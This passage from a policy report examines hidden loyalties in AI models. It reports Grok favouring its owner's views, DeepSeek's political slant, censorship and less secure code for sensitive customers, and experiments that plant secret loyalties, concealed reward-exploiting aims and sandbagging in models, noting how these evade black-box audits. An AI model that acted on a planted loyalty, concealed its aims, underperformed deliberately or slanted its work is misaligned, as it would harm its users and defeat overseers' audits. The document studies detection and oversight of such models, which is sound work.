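The NCSC blamed the defects on bad engineering rather than Chinese state interference. That is a reasonable explanation for such widespread faults, but bad engineering also makes sabotage harder to recognise. Crypto's owners wanted their planted weaknesses to look like mistakes, and a planted weakness would attract little attention in a product with hundreds of real mistakes.

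### Britain's decision in 2020

In January 2020 the government decided that telecoms operators could keep using Huawei equipment under restrictions, with the centre's inspections as one of the safeguards. In May the United States tightened its sanctions, which cut Huawei off from many American tools and components. Huawei would have to redesign products around unfamiliar parts, and the NCSC feared that neither the centre nor the NCSC itself could provide enough assurance about some of those products. In July the government ordered operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

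The inspectors had not caught Huawei serving the Chinese state. Britain's official reason for changing its policy was that it expected to lose the ability to check Huawei's equipment. The United States had also been pressing its allies to exclude Huawei, so the official reason may not have been the only one.

### Two standards with missing records

Inspectors can sometimes see every detail of a design and still not know whether it serves somebody else. Dual_EC_DRBG was a method for generating the unpredictable numbers that computers need to make encryption keys. The US standards agency, NIST, published it in 2006 with the NSA's involvement. The method uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*, and a secret number *s* that changes at each step. In simplified form, the generator calculates *sQ* and releases most of it as output, then calculates *sP* to get its next secret number.

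Some number *e* always exists for which *P* = *eQ*. Working it out from the two points is practically impossible. But whoever picks the points can choose *e* first and calculate *P* from it. That person can then take the output *sQ*, guess the few missing digits, and multiply by *e*:

*e*(*sQ*) = *s*(*eQ*) = *sP*

This gives the generator's next secret number and therefore all its later output. In 2007, two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that a backdoor was possible, but they could not tell from the published points whether anyone had kept *e*. If the designers had derived the points from a public source by a method anyone could repeat, people would have had much less reason to suspect a backdoor.

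Leaked documents provided the evidence that changed most people's minds. *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (Bernstein and Lange, 2016) recounts the September 2013 news reports about a $250-million-a-year NSA programme to weaken commercial encryption. The reports named Dual_EC as an example, and NIST later withdrew it.

Those reports also increased suspicion of an older set of elliptic curves, which NIST standardised in 2000 and which protect much of the web. Schneier (2023), in *Bounty to Recover NIST’s Elliptic Curve Seeds*, stresses that these curves are separate from Dual_EC. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda explains that the designers put an arbitrary number, called a seed, through a hash function and used the result to set the curve's parameters. A hash function is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse, so nobody could start with a weak curve and work back to a seed.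 However, someone who knew of a secret weakness affecting one curve in a million could have tried about a million seeds and published one that produced a weak curve.

The NSA had supplied the seeds without explaining them. Jerry Solinas, the employee who reportedly generated them in 1997, remembered using a joke phrase but had forgotten what it was. In 2023 Valsorda offered a reward for recovering the phrase. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, that one of its internal models had worked out in under half an hour that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock, not from a phrase. Valsorda reported in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) that he had reproduced the result.

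This makes a backdoor much less plausible. A generator started from a clock can produce only a tiny share of the roughly 10⁴⁸ possible seeds, so anyone looking for a rare weak curve would have had far fewer seeds to try. Valsorda also checked the finding, so Anthropic is not the only source for it.

Neither standard had a proper record of where its numbers came from, yet one very probably had a backdoor and the other probably did not. A missing record is therefore a good reason to be careful with a product, but weak evidence that its maker is disloyal. Memory is a poor substitute for a record. Solinas's recollection of a phrase, for example, sent searchers in the wrong direction.

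### Why model weights are harder to check

One part of Huawei's problem, confirming that the version in use matches the one inspected, is easy to solve for an AI model. Auditors can calculate a short digital fingerprint of the file that contains the weights, and a ministry can check that its own copy has the same one. Changing a single weight would change the fingerprint. The ministry should check the model's standing instructions and the surrounding software in the same way. If the model runs on the supplier's machines, though, the ministry mostly has to trust the supplier about which version is running. Crypto's customers had a similar problem, because a friendly government could examine its own machine and honestly report that it was secure while other customers' machines were not.

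The fingerprint shows only that the auditors and the ministry have the same file, not how the developer made it. Weights are more like Huawei's binaries than its source code, because they are the output of a process. The nearest thing to source code is the training data and the programs that ran the training. An inspector could repeat the training and compare the results, but for a leading model this would be enormously expensive, and the results would probably differ anyway.

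One reason is that computers round numbers as they calculate. Imagine a computer that keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Large training runs split their sums among thousands of chips, which may not always add the numbers in the same order, and the tiny differences build up during training. Developers can make training more repeatable, though this usually slows it down. Even then, few outsiders could afford to repeat it.

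Weights are also much harder to read than source code. Programmers write code for other people to understand, and a reviewer may find a line that sends data to the wrong address or skips a password check. A large model has billions of weights, and nobody chose them one by one. A single behaviour usually depends on many weights, and each weight can contribute to many unrelated behaviours, so a loyalty may not be stored in any one place. Researchers can identify some patterns in a model's internal activity, but they cannot yet translate a whole model into something a reviewer could read.

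Even a complete translation might not settle the question. The formula for Dual_EC fits on one page, and experts who fully understood it still couldn't tell whether someone held the secret number. That is another reason for auditors to see the developer's training records. Employees who report something odd will also need protection, since Crypto fired its most troublesome engineer.

Britain assigned oversight of Huawei to part of GCHQ, an agency that also breaks foreign codes. Such an agency has the right skills, but the Swiss case suggests that it might keep a useful flaw secret. At least one body with access to the findings should have nothing to gain from exploiting them.

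A government also needs a plan for replacing a product it can no longer inspect. US procurement law gives officials powers to exclude a risky supplier, but they still have to replace what it sold them. Britain allowed more than seven years to remove Huawei from its 5G networks. Software is quicker to replace than radio masts, but the Pentagon's move away from Anthropic's model was still unfinished after six months. With a similar delay, officials could spend months using a model they believe is working for someone else.

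## Deployed models that favoured an owner or a ruling party: Grok and DeepSeek

Argentina and Iran suspected their cipher machines but could not prove that the supplier was working against them. Outsiders have found it much easier to detect favouritism in AI models. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up the opinions of xAI's owner, Elon Musk, before answering political questions. That autumn, testers measured how closely models from the Chinese company DeepSeek followed the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) line. In both cases, finding out why the model favoured someone was much harder than showing that it did, and neither case establishes that anyone deliberately planted a hidden loyalty of the kind researchers have planted in experiments.

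### Grok and its owner's opinions

Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, heard about the searches from other users and subscribed to Grok to test it himself. In *Grok* (Willison, 2025), a blog post of 11 July, he describes reproducing the behaviour on his first attempt. He asked whom Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanded a one-word answer. Grok displays its reasoning as it works, so he could watch it search the web for Musk's position and then search X, Musk's social network, for his posts on the subject before it answered "Israel". *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that other users saw similar searches when they asked about abortion and US immigration.

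It did not happen every time. When one user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". The wording also mattered. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok ignored the one-word limit, ran five searches and gave a long answer with a table of arguments on both sides.

When Willison asked Grok for its standing instructions and the rules of its search tool, it readily repeated both. Neither mentioned Musk, so they did not support the obvious explanation that xAI had told Grok to follow him. The instructions for controversial subjects were to look for sources representing all sides. Willison's best guess was that Grok connected itself with xAI and xAI with Musk, so it turned to Musk's posts when asked for its own opinion. He thought this was probably unintended.

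xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. When someone asked Grok what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said, so as to align itself with the company. xAI added a line to the standing instructions telling Grok to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. It also published the change.

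The explanation is plausible, because a model trained to promote Musk's views would probably not look them up mainly when asked for its own. But reading the instructions can only rule out a loyalty written into them. Training could have produced the same tendency, by accident or on purpose, and outsiders cannot see xAI's training records. The fix also left the model's weights unchanged, so Grok may still have the tendency, and anyone who can edit the instructions could delete the line that restrains it.

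### Unauthorised instructions and a military contract

Earlier in 2025, people at xAI had twice changed Grok's instructions on purpose and, according to the company, without permission. In February, users found an instruction telling Grok 3 to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, blamed an employee who had not asked for approval, and the company removed the instruction. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on X. xAI said someone had circumvented its review process. It started publishing Grok's instructions and promised extra checks and round-the-clock monitoring.

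The February instruction is the closest thing to a hidden loyalty in Grok's known history. Someone wrote it deliberately, xAI had not announced it, and it protected two named people. But it was badly hidden, because users could get Grok to display it. The May change had no clear beneficiary, although Musk had made similar claims about South Africa. If xAI's accounts are right, one person could change what Grok told the public without a colleague's approval, which a two-person rule is meant to prevent.

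The US government adopted Grok anyway. On 14 July 2025, the day before xAI explained the searches, the Pentagon announced a contract with the company worth up to $200 million, on the same terms as its contracts with several other AI developers. In September, xAI agreed to supply Grok to the federal government for 18 months at $0.42 per agency, according to *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026). In December, the Pentagon announced that it would add Grok to GenAI.mil, and advertised the model's access to real-time information from X. Grok was in use on GenAI.mil by March 2026.

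Grok still favoured Musk after the July fix. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) recounts that in November 2025 it was insisting he was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and better at resurrection than Jesus Christ. Musk blamed users' manipulative prompts. Flattery this absurd is easy to notice, but Uren points out that it also casts doubt on less conspicuous answers that touch Musk's interests. xAI has published little that would resolve that doubt. It released Grok 4 without a system card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's risks and test results, and Hickok notes that the card for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias". The public also cannot test the versions that suppliers build for the government, so the amateur investigation of July 2025 would not have been possible on a military network.

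### What the US government measured in DeepSeek

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four US models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives as the US models.

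The underlying percentages are less dramatic. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that, on one set of questions, DeepSeek's V3.1 model matched misleading CCP talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the US models. CAISI ran the models on its own computers, so a filter on DeepSeek's website could not have caused the difference.

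Language made an even larger difference in CAISI's later test of a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* gives the model a "CCP alignment score" of about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. An agency that tested the model only in English would have missed most of the slant.

Some of this bias could arise without the developer intending it. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in *Nature* by Waight and colleagues, who found that state control of the media influences language models through their training data. Models rate governments more favourably when people ask in the language of a country with tighter media control. Outsiders may also be trying to influence models deliberately. The Moscow-based Pravda network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, and some analysts think it was trying to contaminate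 AI training data.

CAISI also found that agents built on the most secure of the three DeepSeek models were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. This is a serious weakness for a government, but it isn't a loyalty, since anyone could exploit it.

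The evaluators had an interest in the result, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced as proof that "American AI dominates". Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, calls the evaluation a hit piece and points out that it contains no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or stolen data. That is a fair objection to treating the evaluation as proof of espionage. But the lack of evidence does not clear DeepSeek, since benchmarks would probably miss a backdoor that needed an exact phrase, and it does not refute the findings on political slant.

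### Less secure code for Tibet

CrowdStrike, an American security company, looked for political effects in coding, a task that has nothing to do with politics. Its report *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests on the full DeepSeek-R1 model, which the company ran directly from its published weights. The researchers combined each of 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a financial institution in Tibet or an organisation run by Uyghurs. They sent every combination five times, making 30,250 requests to each model tested. A second AI model graded the code. On 85 samples that a human also graded, its verdicts on whether the code was vulnerable matched the human's 91% of the time.

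Without any such description, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time, close to the 16% Uren gives for a Western open model. When the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike describes this rise of 8.2 percentage points, from a base of 19%, as an increase of almost 50%.

Uren suspects that CrowdStrike picked out its worst results, because it gives an exact rate for that one combination and not for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general. A rough calculation shows why this matters. Each description went with 50 tasks sent five times, which makes 250 answers. If the description had no effect and the answers were independent, the typical chance error in each result would be

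√(0.19 × 0.81 ÷ 250) ≈ 2.5 percentage points

The worst of 121 results would then usually be about 25% even if R1 treated every customer alike, so 27.2% is less remarkable than it looks. Better evidence comes from CrowdStrike's broader finding of statistically significant increases for several descriptions. The ones it names, Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, are all sensitive subjects for the CCP, and chance would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

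The researchers also asked for a complete web application for a Uyghur community. R1 built one with a working sign-up form and an administrator's panel, but the application never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel. R1's code had severe flaws every time they repeated the request. When they asked for a football fan club's website instead, the flaws were much milder.

R1's refusals show the political influence more directly. It refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases R1's reasoning contained a plan for the whole answer, sometimes with a note that the group was "sensitive", but its reply said only that it could not help. CrowdStrike tested R1 outside DeepSeek's app and its filters, so this behaviour must come from the weights.

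### In the weights or in the service

A model's behaviour can also depend on who runs it. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2026) presents a way to detect this without deciding which political answers are correct. The researchers put the same questions to eight models, converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how far each model's answers were, on average, from the other models' answers. In a second method, they used an AI judge to score answers for evasion and slant.

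On 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China, the copy of R1 on DeepSeek's own service stood out clearly, but a copy hosted by Amazon did not. On 100 questions about American politics, the two copies were almost indistinguishable. The method also showed that Meta's chatbot gave unusual answers to questions about Meta, while the openly available version of the same Llama 4 model did not.

The result for Amazon's copy seems to contradict CAISI and CrowdStrike, who found political effects in the weights. Most likely, both the weights and DeepSeek's service contribute, and Arbabi and Kerschbaum's test detected only the larger combined effect. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) also attributes R1's censorship to both training and deployment. An agency therefore has to test the copy it will use, on the service that will run it.

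Researchers can also look for the cause inside the model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) presents a method for comparing the internal activity of two models without specifying in advance what differences to look for. The method found a pattern linked to Chinese government positions in both DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. The researchers then wrote 30 neutral questions on subjects such as Tiananmen Square to see how answers changed as they strengthened or weakened the pattern.

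It is less clear whether a customer can remove the slant. Independent groups have edited R1's weights and report that the edited model answers sensitive questions and performs nearly as well as the original. But the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official guidance. Both findings may be right, because stopping a model from refusing is probably easier than correcting how it frames a subject.

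The slant can also spread to other companies' products. Arbabi and Kerschbaum trained a small Llama model on mixtures of answers from DeepSeek and Claude. The more DeepSeek answers they used, the more the Llama model deviated on Chinese subjects, and they could detect the change after a single pass through the data. A ministry that refuses to buy Chinese models could still get the slant from an American supplier that had trained its model on their output.

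### What this says about intent

DeepSeek almost certainly intended some of the censorship. China's rules for generative AI require services to "adhere to core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity, and a model that drafts an answer and then drops it behaves much as a developer trying to comply would want. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *DeepSeek Unmasked* goes further and accuses DeepSeek of covertly manipulating its results, as Chinese law requires. "Covertly" is doubtful, because the law is public and journalists found the censorship by asking about Tiananmen Square. Still, users may not expect it on subjects that the law doesn't clearly cover. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* found that DeepSeek switched to CCP messaging in about a quarter of its answers on sensitive subjects in other countries.

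The insecure code was much less visible, but probably nobody planned it. CrowdStrike thinks it may be a case of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of behaviour has unexpected bad effects elsewhere. R1 may have learned negative associations with words such as "Uyghurs" and then done worse work whenever they appeared. Some of the code for the Tibetan financial institution was not valid in its programming language, which also suggests that the flaws were accidental, since a saboteur would want code that ran well enough for the customer to install it.

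A coding agent that writes less secure software for Tibetan organisations harms them whether or not the weakness is deliberate. It helps anyone who wants to break into their systems, and the Chinese state is an obvious candidate. But a government that took the insecure code as proof of a plot would repeat the Turkish courts' mistake of inferring a purpose from a pattern of behaviour.

### Newer DeepSeek models

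The slant persisted in DeepSeek's 2026 models. Quelle and colleagues asked 19 models to write social media posts based on 50 uncontroversial facts and on 50 well-supported statements critical of China, such as that the military violently suppressed the 1989 protests. The uncontroversial facts served as a control, because a model that avoids all politics would score low on both. The figures show how often each model wrote a post that kept the statement intact:

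| Model | Uncontroversial facts | Statements critical of China |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 88% | 24% |
| GLM 5.2 (Z.ai) | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 95% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 70% | 83% |

Z.ai is also Chinese, but its model behaved much like the Western ones, at least in English, the only language tested. Chinese law alone therefore cannot explain DeepSeek's results, and the developer's own choices must matter. Moonshot's service blocked 55 of 200 requests critical of China before they reached its model, Kimi, so this filtering accounts for part of Kimi's low score.

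The study did not include Grok. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek again in the spring of 2026, but NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* covers only capability and cost. It does not report whether the newer model is still slanted or easy to hijack.

### The federal rule against political slant

On 23 July 2025, soon after the Grok story, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The neutrality requirement is partly a disclosure rule, because developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

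*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) explains how agencies should apply the order. The White House budget office issued the memo, M-26-04, in December 2025, and it expires after two years unless the office extends it. Every supplier has to provide an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way for users to report biased answers, and a model, system or data card. An agency can also ask for the model's standing instructions, the results of bias tests, details of training done abroad, and any changes made to comply with a foreign government's rules. Agencies should avoid demanding a model's weights where they can. They can end the contract if a supplier refuses to correct a violation.

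The memo's effect on the four problems described above would probably have been as follows:

| Problem | Documents every supplier provides | Documents an agency may also request |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's February instruction | Unlikely to reveal it | Would reveal it if the supplier handed over the current instructions |
| Grok's searches for Musk's views | Unlikely to reveal them | Would reveal them only if testers looked at the searches as well as the answers |
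| DeepSeek's censorship | Might reveal it if the developer reported it | Should reveal it, through the questions about foreign training and foreign rules |
| DeepSeek's less secure code | Unlikely to reveal it | Unlikely to reveal it, unless someone ran coding tests with political references |

Even these estimates are generous, because the rule does not cover some of the most important cases. It exempts national security systems, and so most of the security chain, though it encourages agencies to apply it there where practicable. Agencies also need not apply it to models they obtain under a free, open-source licence, as anyone can with DeepSeek-R1, though they should still check such models before using them. They have to add the new terms to existing contracts, such as xAI's deal of September 2025, only "to the extent practicable".

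The agency buying the model decides whether it complies, relying mainly on what the supplier provides. Hickok objects that suppliers in effect grade themselves and that they, not the government, receive the complaints about biased answers. The second criticism is slightly too strong, because Vought also requires agencies to set up their own process for users to report violations. The government also has some capacity to test models. FedScoop (2025) reported that the government's USAi platform lets agencies compare models and measure their biases. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* announced that CAISI would help with the platform's evaluations. But M-26-04 does not require an independent test before an agency buys a model.

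### Who decides what is neutral

One objection to the rule is that the government of the day decides what counts as neutral. The order's title names the bias that worried the president, and the same administration writes the rule, interprets it and awards the contracts. The rule could therefore encourage a supplier that wanted to keep its contracts to tilt its model towards whoever was in office, even though the rule forbids models that favour a political faction.

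Defenders of the rule can reply that its text requires truthfulness and neutrality, not particular answers, and that most of the memo concerns documents. The rule applies only to what the government buys, so a company can still sell a different model to everyone else. If a government could set no standards, it would have to accept whatever slant its suppliers preferred.

The reply defends the order's wording better than its enforcement. A coalition of civil society groups, including Hickok's own, told the budget office that Grok violated the order, citing answers that made claims about "white genocide" and questioned the Holocaust death toll. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had told senators that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". Yet the administration kept expanding its use of Grok. It may have had good reasons, such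 as a corrected government version, but it did not publish test results that would let outsiders judge. If agencies published their tests and the models' answers, critics could see whether officials applied the same standard to a model whose politics they liked.

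## Experiments in which auditors look for a planted loyalty

Users noticed Grok's interest in Elon Musk because the model displayed its searches, and testers found DeepSeek's slant because they knew which subjects to ask about. Someone who planted a loyalty on purpose would try to prevent both kinds of discovery. Researchers have begun to study this harder case by planting loyalties and other hidden aims in models and then trying to find them. Because they know what was planted, they can count how often an audit finds it.

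### A loyalty to one politician

The most direct test so far is Lamerton and Roger's *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained three open Qwen models, with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, to favour one politician, whose name they withheld. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the models encouraged the user, even towards violence. Otherwise they nearly always behaved like ordinary assistants.

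All three models showed the loyalty in about 70% of the 200 test conversations that met these conditions. It appeared at most once in 40 conversations when the user supported the politician but had no extreme intentions, and at most once in 100 when an extreme user supported a different politician. In everyday conversation, the models' word choice hardly differed from the originals'.

A cruder version of the 7B model, which the researchers built for comparison, was less selective. It gave encouragement in 19% of conversations with extremists who supported other politicians, mostly when those politicians resembled the intended beneficiary. It even encouraged 39% of the extremists who opposed the beneficiary. Auditors would therefore have more evidence to find if a plotter trained the model carelessly.

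### What the auditors knew and how they asked

One group of auditors knew only that models can have hidden objectives, and a second knew that they were looking for a secret loyalty. A third group also knew what kind of conversation activated the loyalty, and a fourth knew the beneficiary's name instead. A fifth group knew both, so they only had to confirm the loyalty.

The researchers tried five questioning techniques at each level of knowledge. They asked the model directly whom it served. They wrote the first words of its answer and let it continue, and separately did the same with a supposedly private notepad. They removed the chat format and had the model complete a plain text about an assistant's loyalty. They also let it write the user's side of the conversation, in case it produced the kind of user it had learned to respond to.

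Each technique had ten prompts, and the researchers collected three answers to each, making 30 answers for every model and level of knowledge. An AI judge picked out apparent successes, which the researchers then checked by hand. The table shows the share of answers that exposed the loyalty, with all five techniques combined:

| What the auditors knew | 1.5B model | 7B model | 32B model | Best single result |
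|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The activation condition | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The beneficiary | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% | 17% |
| Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% | 33% |

Knowing the activation condition did not help the auditors unless they also knew the beneficiary's name. Knowing only the name helped a little, and direct questions to the 7B model then worked in five of 30 attempts. The auditors also learned nothing from the cruder model until they knew the beneficiary.

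A real auditor would have found the successes harder to recognise. Across all the models, the AI judge flagged 106 answers, but only 71 were correct. Models often invent a secret loyalty when asked leading questions, and the researchers could discard the inventions only because they knew the truth. On the other hand, the judge's instructions required the right politician, condition and behaviour, so a partial admission counted as a failure, though a real auditor might have followed it up.

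Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an AI agent that audits other models by holding long conversations with them. It had 20 conversations with each model at each level of knowledge. Its scores for the loyal models stayed close to those for the originals until it was given both the beneficiary and the condition, when it brought out the loyal behaviour in 40 to 50% of conversations. But with the same information, it also got loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations with the original 1.5B model, which had no planted loyalty, compared with 40% for the loyal version, perhaps because a small model with weak safeguards will help extremists regardless of whom they support.

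Petri may also have failed because the loyalty appeared less reliably in its conversations than in the researchers' own tests. The loyalty may have depended on a particular style of conversation. A loyalty this fragile is hard to find, but also less useful to the beneficiary. Lamerton and Roger expect that a well-resourced attacker could make it more reliable.

### What thirty failures can rule out

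If a technique has a chance *p* of exposing the loyalty on each attempt, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a technique that works one time in ten, the chance of 30 failures is

0.9³⁰ ≈ 4%

Thirty failures therefore make a success rate above about 10% unlikely. A technique with a 5% success rate would still have about a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) of failing all thirty times. Combining the five techniques gives 150 failures per model, which lowers the limit for their average success rate to about 2%.

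These limits are somewhat optimistic because the attempts were not fully independent. Three answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. If they always agreed, the researchers would effectively have had ten attempts per technique, and ten failures rule out only success rates above about 26%.

A more serious problem is that the limits apply only to the kind of input the auditors tried. Suppose that one request in 10,000 meets the activation condition and that the model then acts on its loyalty 70% of the time. The loyalty would appear in seven of every 100,000 requests, so an auditor who sent 30 typical requests would have a 99.8% chance of missing it. Yet if half a million people, about the number who use generative AI daily at the Pentagon, each sent the model one request a day, it would act on its loyalty about 35 times a day.

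The auditor would need to send about 43,000 typical requests for a 95% chance of seeing the loyalty at least once. A computer can easily send that many, but a person or program must still notice the bad answer among the others, and a slightly softened intelligence warning would not stand out.

### Changing only the name

Auditors can get stronger evidence by comparing named beneficiaries with matched controls, running the same conversation several times and changing only the name of the person who stands to gain. A model that is too willing to help extremists will help all of them, so the difference between names is more informative than how often the model helps any one person. An auditor could use this comparison to avoid accusing the original 1.5B model.

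Lamerton and Roger tried this on the 7B model, using auditors who knew both the beneficiary and the condition. With the five questioning techniques, 18% of 50 answers showed an apparent loyalty to the real beneficiary, compared with 4 to 8% for four other politicians. Petri's scores also distinguished the real beneficiary on three of its four scales. When Petri was given the name but not the condition, its scores showed no meaningful difference.

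The gap between 18% and 8% is suggestive but not conclusive. With 50 answers per name, the plausible range for the real beneficiary is about 10% to 31%, which overlaps the ranges for the other names. Auditors would need roughly 170 answers per name to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

Auditors would also have to test many names and situations. Fifty possible beneficiaries and 20 possible conditions make 1,000 combinations, which would require 20,000 automated conversations at 20 per combination. Lamerton and Roger consider such an exhaustive search too expensive, even for a moderately long list. That seems right for a small research team, but a defence ministry could probably afford it for its most sensitive models. If chance alone produced a suspicious result in one comparison out of 20, the ministry would get about 50 false leads, and repeating those tests with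 new conversations would eliminate most of them.

The method assumes the beneficiary is on the list. Crypto AG's customers could not have listed its real owners, although testing for loyalty to the United States would have been close enough. The method also assumes the controls are comparable to the beneficiary. Models have read far more about a president than about a junior minister and may treat them differently for innocent reasons. But controls can also be too similar to the beneficiary. The cruder 7B model favoured politicians who resembled its beneficiary, so an auditor who used only them as controls might have seen little difference and cleared the model. The test conversations must also meet the activation condition, or come close to it.

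### Reading the training data

An inspector who reads the training data does not have to guess what activates the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger mixed the examples that teach the loyalty into ordinary conversations in three different proportions. They then had a small commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate 100 random conversations from each mixture on how concerning they were as training data. The inspecting model did not know about the politician. These are the results for conversations that received the highest rating:

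| Share of planted examples in the data | Conversations with the highest rating | Of these, planted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

Dilution hardly protected the developer's customers, because the loyalty still appeared in 56 to 65% of suitable conversations. Questioning worked even less well on these models than on the others. When the auditors knew only who the beneficiary was, no technique exposed the loyalty in more than one answer out of 30.

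Precision fell as the planted examples became rarer, just as an accurate test of army officers can flag mostly innocent people when few of them are disloyal. In each sample, the inspecting model gave the highest rating to two harmless conversations. With numbers this small, the 2% false-alarm rate is only a rough guide. At a realistic scale, such as 250 malicious documents hidden among 100 million, that rate would leave people with about two million harmless documents to check.

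Finding one clearly planted document out of the 250 is enough to start an investigation, and its origin may lead the inspector to the others. Narrow loyalties may be easier to find this way than simple backdoors, because they seem to need more training examples. In the same experiment, the model learned a backdoor that responded to one fixed phrase from far fewer examples.

However, these planted examples were unusually easy to spot because they showed an assistant encouraging political violence. Examples that taught a model to tone down warnings about one faction might look like ordinary cautious editing. Lamerton and Roger also point to research in which models picked up traits from data that looked innocuous. If a plotter can instil a loyalty this way, reading the data may reveal nothing. The inspector also depends on the developer to hand over all the data it used, much as the inspectors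 in Banbury depended on Huawei for its source code.

### The teams that had the data

An earlier experiment suggests how much access matters. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes how one group trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scores its answers during training, and to conceal that aim. Separate teams then tried to discover it. Their task was similar to finding a hidden loyalty, although the aim was not a loyalty because nobody stood to benefit from it.

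Three of the four teams succeeded. The fourth, which had neither the training data nor the weights, failed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, attributes the successes largely to samples of the training data. A single team's result doesn't show whether the data or the weights mattered more. The successful teams could also look for a habit that affected many kinds of answers, whereas the Qwen models' loyalty appeared only in a narrow set of conversations.

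Access to a model's internals does not guarantee success either. In a later contest, run with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), auditors looked for models that deliberately underperformed. Ten methods failed to identify them reliably, including some that examined the models' internal activity.

### Looking inside the model

Contests between human teams are slow, and nobody can repeat them once the players know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent and gave it 56 models to investigate. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours and was further trained not to admit it. One behaviour, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, is close to a hidden loyalty with a broad activation condition.

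The agent made ten guesses about each model, and one correct guess counted as a success. Using only normal conversation, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58%. With that tool, a second AI model wrote many different openings for plain text, and the model under investigation completed them outside the chat format. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity did worse. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models but slightly reduced it on models with stronger training against disclosure.

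Banerjee and Aarne's advice is still the safer guide for a narrow loyalty, although these results seem to contradict it. They consider testing inputs and outputs inadequate for national security and recommend combining examination of a model's internals with audits of its training data. They also want developers to repeat the tests on each saved version of a model during training. The AuditBench results are a weaker guide because many of the behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, and several of the best techniques need more control over the model than a chat window gives.

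In one of the 14 behaviours, the model gives only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Normal questioning rarely exposed this, and none of the tools for examining internal activity helped. But when a tool had the model write the user's part, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed up this clue and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 investigations of the two models with weaker training against disclosure. Lamerton and Roger had no success with a similar technique until they supplied the politician's name. This may be partly because they used a fixed set of prompts, whereas an agent can pursue a clue.

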